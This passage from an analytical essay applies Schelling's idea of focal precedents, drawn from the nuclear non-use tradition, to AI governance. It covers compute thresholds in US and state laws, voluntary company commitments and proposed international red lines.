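John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, tried to get rid of the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Schelling takes the story from a history by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In February 1953 Dulles urged the National Security Council to break down a "false distinction". That October he said, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Within weeks Eisenhower approved a policy under which nuclear weapons would be as available as other munitions. During a crisis over Quemoy in March 1955, he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

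Bundy and Schelling both read that remark as an exhortation rather than a decision to act. In Schelling's view, the officials could not end the taboo by declaring it over, because it existed in other people's minds. Actually using the weapons might have done more to weaken it. Bundy suggests that when Dulles discussed atomic bombs for the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, he hoped partly to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

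Dulles's frustration supports Schelling's view that a line can constrain officials who think it has no rational basis. But in February 1953 the record of non-use was less than eight years old and the Korean War was still going on. Much of the resistance Dulles met must therefore have come from something other than precedent, probably horror at what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Johnson, by contrast, appealed to the record of non-use. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," he said in September 1964, adding that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling takes this to mean that the nuclear powers had an investment in non-use that grew each year. Some of those years presumably brought no serious temptation to use nuclear weapons, but they still lengthened the record that a later president would break by using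 them.

The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon meant to kill with radiation at distances where its blast and heat are comparatively moderate. In the early 1960s, and again under President Carter, opponents argued that because its effects were milder, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger bomb, and that this would open the way to using larger ones. They feared a gradual drift like the one Ken Binmore saw among his student bargainers. Schelling calls their argument valid, though he does not say whether it should have been decisive.

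Critics objected to peaceful nuclear explosions for much the same reason. Engineers had proposed using them to blast new river beds in northern Russia and a bypass canal for the Nile. Another scheme, in the 1970s, would have generated electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy experts dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument. They seem to have felt that even a useful explosion would accustom people to nuclear explosions.

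### The Berlin memo

Schelling did not always rule out crossing the nuclear threshold. In July 1961, while the Soviet Union was challenging the Western position in West Berlin, he wrote a memo on nuclear strategy for Kennedy, which Gavin (2026) examines in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should "plan for a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying the target would be incidental to the message. Gavin interprets this as advice to be ready for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

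The memo applies the reasoning of Appendix A. It treats a first strike as an offer about the rules of the war, and lists "precedent" among the things Soviet leaders would perceive in it. But the memo fits poorly with the claim that there is no natural stopping place between zero and many. Gavin quotes Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, who objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and then the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to seize the advantage of a full first strike. Nitze's sequence is a more alarming version of Schelling's own question about ten bombs and eleven.

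Schelling could answer that crossing the line would frighten the Soviet leaders because they recognised it. On that view, though, the tradition is something a government can use by breaking it, and perhaps only once. He was willing to weigh it against other goals. In a passage about coercing China in *Arms and Influence*, also quoted by Gavin, he suggests that the issues at stake might equal or exceed in seriousness "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions" (p. 188).

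### Rival explanations

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), gives more weight to morality. She argues that a worldwide antinuclear movement helped bring many people to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent, and that this belief shaped what leaders considered legitimate. She defines the taboo as the belief that using the weapons is wrong, so the record of non-use alone is not enough to show that it exists.

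Schelling also writes of a taboo, and even a curse, so the two accounts overlap. They differ over leaders without moral qualms, who on Schelling's account may still hold back because they fear what other states will do once the line no longer holds. Moral revulsion may still have drawn everyone's attention to this particular line, and it would help explain why "none" prevailed over the equally simple "no limits".

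T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), thinks "taboo" is too strong, since governments have repeatedly considered using the weapons and still plan for their use. He explains the tradition by the weapons' terrible physical effects and the damage to the reputation of a state that used them. This account fits Dulles and the Berlin memo better than a taboo does. But nuclear use damages a state's reputation only if other states see it as a breach, so that part of his explanation needs something like Schelling's threshold. The physical effects could deter even a leader who had never heard of the tradition.

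The simplest alternative explanation for non-use is that states feared retaliation or had no military need for nuclear weapons. Schelling accepts that fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from using them against each other. His other cases involve enemies without nuclear weapons: North Korea and China in the Korean War, North Vietnam, Egypt in 1973, Argentina in 1982 and the Afghan resistance in the 1980s. He is particularly impressed that the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan without, as far as he knew, any public discussion of using nuclear weapons.

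None of these cases proves that the taboo caused the restraint. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, so Truman could fear a wider war even though North Korea and China had no bomb. Britain did not need nuclear weapons to defeat Argentina. Guerrillas scattered across mountains make poor targets for nuclear weapons, which may be why nobody discussed using them. The Israeli case is stronger evidence, because Egyptian armies were in the desert, far from civilians. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wonders whether Egypt and Syria attacked partly because they expected the taboo to restrain Israel. But Israel may also have held back because the Soviet Union backed Egypt.

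Schelling's best evidence of shared expectations is Soviet military spending. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. Schelling points out that this capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Fear of retaliation explains why both sides wanted a limit, and the spending suggests that they expected it to lie between nuclear and conventional weapons.

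### What Americans say in surveys

Survey experiments challenge the idea that the public regards nuclear use as unthinkable. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion among Americans. Support for using nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they had an advantage over conventional weapons in destroying critical targets. Opponents seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that could lead other states to use them against the United States or its allies. This fear is evidence against a moral taboo, but it is close to Schelling's own reason for restraint.

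Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to consider a war with Iran that the United States would win on the ground after losing about 20,000 soldiers, but could end sooner with a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians. A majority put protecting the troops and achieving American war aims first, even when that meant killing millions of foreign civilians.

In 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues presented versions of this scenario to 2,957 American adults (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). They varied how many soldiers would die in the ground war and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

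| American deaths expected in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth chose the strike even when only 100 soldiers were at risk. At 40,000 deaths, no more than half supported it, whereas Sagan and Valentino found majority support at 20,000. The samples differ, so the lower support does not show that Americans have become more cautious.

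When few or no American deaths were expected, people supported the two strikes about equally, although one would kill twenty times as many civilians. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, a loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. People could also be noticing whether a weapon is nuclear and paying little attention to the scale of its use, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Another result is relevant to the neutron bomb. Overall support for using nuclear weapons rose when people who had first considered only the strike killing 2 million were later offered the smaller one as well. Some who had rejected the larger strike apparently accepted the less deadly one.

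Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and the theory behind it problematic.

The surveys also do not match Schelling's argument, because they measure individuals' preferences, whereas a focal precedent depends on what governments expect of each other. A president might share the majority's preference and still hold back because allies and enemies would treat a nuclear strike as the end of a rule. But the results suggest that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

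### The tradition in late 2026

By December 2026, more than 81 years had passed since the bombing of Nagasaki without another use of nuclear weapons in war. Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats since invading Ukraine in 2022, but it has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 without using theirs. In 2005 Schelling worried that a military emergency might tempt one of the two to try "some limited experiment", with no history from which either could predict what would happen next.

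Formal support for the convention against using nuclear weapons has lagged behind the record of non-use. Schelling knew of no stronger argument for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty than its symbolic effect, because ratification by nearly 200 countries would reinforce that convention as well as the one against testing. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

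## First rules and voluntary commitments as precedents for AI agreements

Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) have only a few years of precedents for restraint, consisting of thresholds in statutes, company pledges and summit declarations. Many are weak, and some have lapsed. One argument for making such rules anyway is that negotiators of later, larger agreements will settle on the terms the first ones used.

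Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) apply part of this argument to limits on the computing power used to train AI models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, they write that existing laws and bills with such limits are "setting a precedent" for proposed treaties. They do not explain in that passage why a treaty negotiator should care about an earlier statute.

In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams builds explicitly on Schelling to argue that a law can change behaviour without sanctions when people need to coordinate, because it leads each person to expect the others to follow it. A bystander who directs traffic through a junction cannot fine anyone, but drivers obey because ignoring the signals risks a crash. McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in 2005 with a game in which both players do badly if both insist on their own way. A message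 that pointed to one outcome made that outcome more common, even when players could see that the message was chosen at random.

The same reasoning shows when an unenforced rule would be useless. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to stop at a published line. If both stop, each gets 3. If both go on, each gets 1. If only one stops, it gets 0. If the company that goes on alone gets 4, going on is better whatever the other does, and the line changes nothing. If it gets only 2, perhaps because it fears an accident, stopping is better when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the other stops. This is true when *p* is more than one half, so a line that raised this chance from 40% to 60% would lead both companies to stop instead of going on.

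Governments may well be unable to find terms for a broad AI treaty that they would all accept. In his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that Washington has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they are right, a broad treaty has no bargaining range at present, and no precedent will create one.

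Narrower deals look more promising. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with agreements every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

### Thresholds for training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It tends to rise with the model's capabilities, and regulators can measure it more easily than danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American legislators kept using the threshold.

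| Rule | Main compute threshold | Further test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
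| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute costs above $100 million | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |

EU negotiators chose a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, ten times lower than the 10^26 in Biden's order, even though they reached their political agreement about six weeks after it. A preference for round powers of ten narrows the options but doesn't favor either number, so a future treaty would start with two rival precedents.

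The case for a focal precedent is stronger within the United States. When California enacted SB 53, the federal reporting rule it might have matched no longer existed. But Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills and may have reused his own draft. He also gave a reason for the figure in the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, explaining that companies above it are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models.

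A law can also copy a number from an earlier bill without copying the rule attached to it. An analysis of SB 1047 by the California State Assembly describes a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 instead adds fine-tuning operations to the original total.

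New York's RAISE Act comes closest to the kind of bargain Schelling described, because the legislature and the governor wanted different things and settled on terms another state had already accepted. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks California's.

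The New York negotiators also had other reasons to settle close to California's law. Companies can comply more cheaply with two similar laws than with two different ones, and Schelling sets aside cases where negotiators want uniformity for its own sake. Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill, which gave New York a reason not to act alone. The negotiators didn't copy everything, since New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while California generally allows 15 days.

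The episode also supports the worry that weak first rules hold back stronger ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a test based on compute with one based on revenue, which reduced the number of developers with heavier duties. A laboratory with billions in investment but few sales could now escape those duties. Still, California's law may have helped the bill get signed as well as weakened it, since nobody knows what Hochul would have signed without a model to copy.

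Treaty proposals tend to share the law's unit, computing operations, more than its numbers. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, most of them far below the figures in law. One proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, appeared in August 2023, two months before Biden's order, so its use of compute cannot have come from the order. The popularity of compute can be explained without precedent, because advanced chips are countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. The proposals are also researchers' opening suggestions, which makes them weak evidence of where governments would settle.

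Any fixed compute threshold will soon be out of date. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Biden signed his order in October 2023, and the 38 months from then to December 2026 amount to 4.75 halvings. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when he signed it would now take about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

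California's legislators expected their AI rules to need revision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 provides for annual updates to its definitions, and in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller models may later need legislation of their own. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review want treaty members to meet yearly to revise the threshold, while others want it revised every couple of months. A number that changes so often is a poor focal point, but later negotiators could still copy the procedure for changing it.

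### From the White House to Paris

Voluntary commitments don't contain a fixed number that can go out of date, but much of their wording is loose enough that companies can disagree about what they promised. In July 2023 seven American companies told the White House that they would put their most powerful new models through internal and external testing before release. The companies intended these pledges as a stopgap until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

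At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies went further by promising to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

The Paris Call of November 2026 names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid its groundwork. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers that signed it agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second "as appropriate". The Call omits the Seoul promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous. Developers instead promise mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc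 (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it too weak.

The qualifiers reappeared from one text to the next, but the strictest promise did not. The companies might have taken the qualifiers from the earlier texts, but they had much the same interests each time and could have arrived at the same loose wording independently.

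A stronger precedent was available in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders and ministers signed in September 2026 and the President of the Republic of Finland published. It called for mandatory testing before deployment, and for states to explore an institution that could convene them when models cross capability thresholds. Seven weeks later, the Paris Call cited this document in the same sentence as Seoul. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both, yet the Paris Call did not describe testing as mandatory. The obvious difference is that the Paris Call also needed the companies' signatures, and the September terms may have been unacceptable to them, however prominent the precedent was.

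Even the Paris Call's content and membership took time to settle. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and is open to others. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine, including Britain and Japan, and adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Google and Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

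Companies have kept these promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Because these scores measure disclosure, a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would score too low. The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that twelve companies had published the kind of safety policy that the Seoul signatories had promised, fewer than the number that had signed.

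Critics can still use a broken pledge as a standard. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. They could not punish the company, but they could cite its pledge instead of first having to argue that it owed the public an account.

Pledges have also become law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. This format closely resembles that of the Seoul commitments and has the same main weakness, which is that each company still chooses its own thresholds. This is probably the best evidence that later rules inherit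 the looseness of earlier ones.

McAdams's theory suggests which parts of the Paris Call might work without enforcement. Companies and governments all gain if they classify incidents the same way and publish test results in a common format, so the first version may well last. A promise to accept costly outside testing may not hold without enforcement if a rival can get ahead by skipping the tests.

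Anthropic has since offered another kind of precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Fourteen days is a simple figure that rivals or legislators could adopt, but it is too early to know whether any will.

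### Does AI have a line as plain as "no nuclears"?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviour too dangerous to allow. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts backed it. The call makes almost the full argument from precedent, since it asks governments to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments until all advanced developers are accountable to shared thresholds. Support has continued, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Volker Türk asked for agreed red lines in September 2026. But by early December governments had not reached an agreement on red lines.

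One critic objected that AI offers no particular "Schelling threshold", and that vague red lines would cause confusion and conflict later. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and helped organise the call, conceded that lines on AI behaviour have grey areas, but replied that people can create a threshold where none exists. He said safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants allow about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but it matters that the industry has one. A technical body could define the AI limits and update them as the science improves.

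Segerie is right that a line can be arbitrary. The safety of Pusan's harbour in the Korean War, for example, began more or less by accident. But a numerical risk limit works for nuclear plants because a regulator can refuse a licence, so operators don't have to guess where others will stop. Rival states have no such regulator, and if one drifts from a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000, the other will see no sign of it.

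The same difficulty affects one of Segerie's more precise candidates, which he takes from OpenAI's safety framework. It would halt development, until adequate safeguards exist, once AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Engineers at the company might disagree about whether this had happened, and outsiders would depend on the company's records, whereas people can recognise a nuclear explosion without a technical body.

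Some red lines for AI are simple, total prohibitions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-developed bioweapons is similar, and could build on the 1972 convention that already outlaws such weapons. Both rules would be easy to remember and leave little room for reinterpretation, but compliance would be hard to check. They also govern what people do with AI, whereas much of the worry behind the red lines campaign is about how powerful and how controllable the models become. To address that worry, negotiators would probably have to create a line, as Segerie says, and then find a way for each side to see whether the other had crossed it.

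### Agreeing terms before a crisis

Schelling closes chapter 3 of *The Strategy of Conflict* with advice on what enemies should arrange before a war makes it hard to talk (pp. 77–80). He says they should keep channels open and settle who may send and receive messages, and on what authority. They should also think about mediators early, because during a war they may have no time to find one both sides accept.

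Wilkinson and colleagues give similar advice about AI, framed in terms of precedent and crisis planning. They expect rapid progress only after a disaster makes inaction unacceptable, and they want governments to have draft treaties ready by then. The drafts should fix the main obligations in advance and leave other parts as modules that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. They also recommend agreeing on red lines beforehand and setting up back-channels modelled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

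Schelling was thinking of enemies who might lose the means to talk, while governments in an AI crisis could talk but would be short of time. His game with a midnight deadline suggests this difference may be smaller than it looks. When nobody has time for another round of offers, a text everyone has already read has a large advantage over a better but unseen one.

The example in the Chatham House paper is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to act on it, which supports the claim that a prepared text saves time. It is weaker evidence that the first draft sets the terms, because the final deal divided developing countries into two groups and gave one of them later deadlines. The negotiators also worked within the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had been in use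 for nearly three decades, and AI has no comparable treaty.

A crisis may not bring the parties together. Wilkinson and colleagues think it is most likely to do so if it harms all the major powers equally and its cause is clear. They treat COVID-19 as a warning, since governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

By Schelling's reasoning, the number of drafts also matters. If the European and American compute thresholds, the September call and the Paris Call are all available, negotiators in a hurry may lose time choosing between them. Trump's speech in September 2026 was a flat refusal, so it added no further option. If the United States later wants an agreement, the speech will have done less to displace the existing texts than a detailed American alternative would have.
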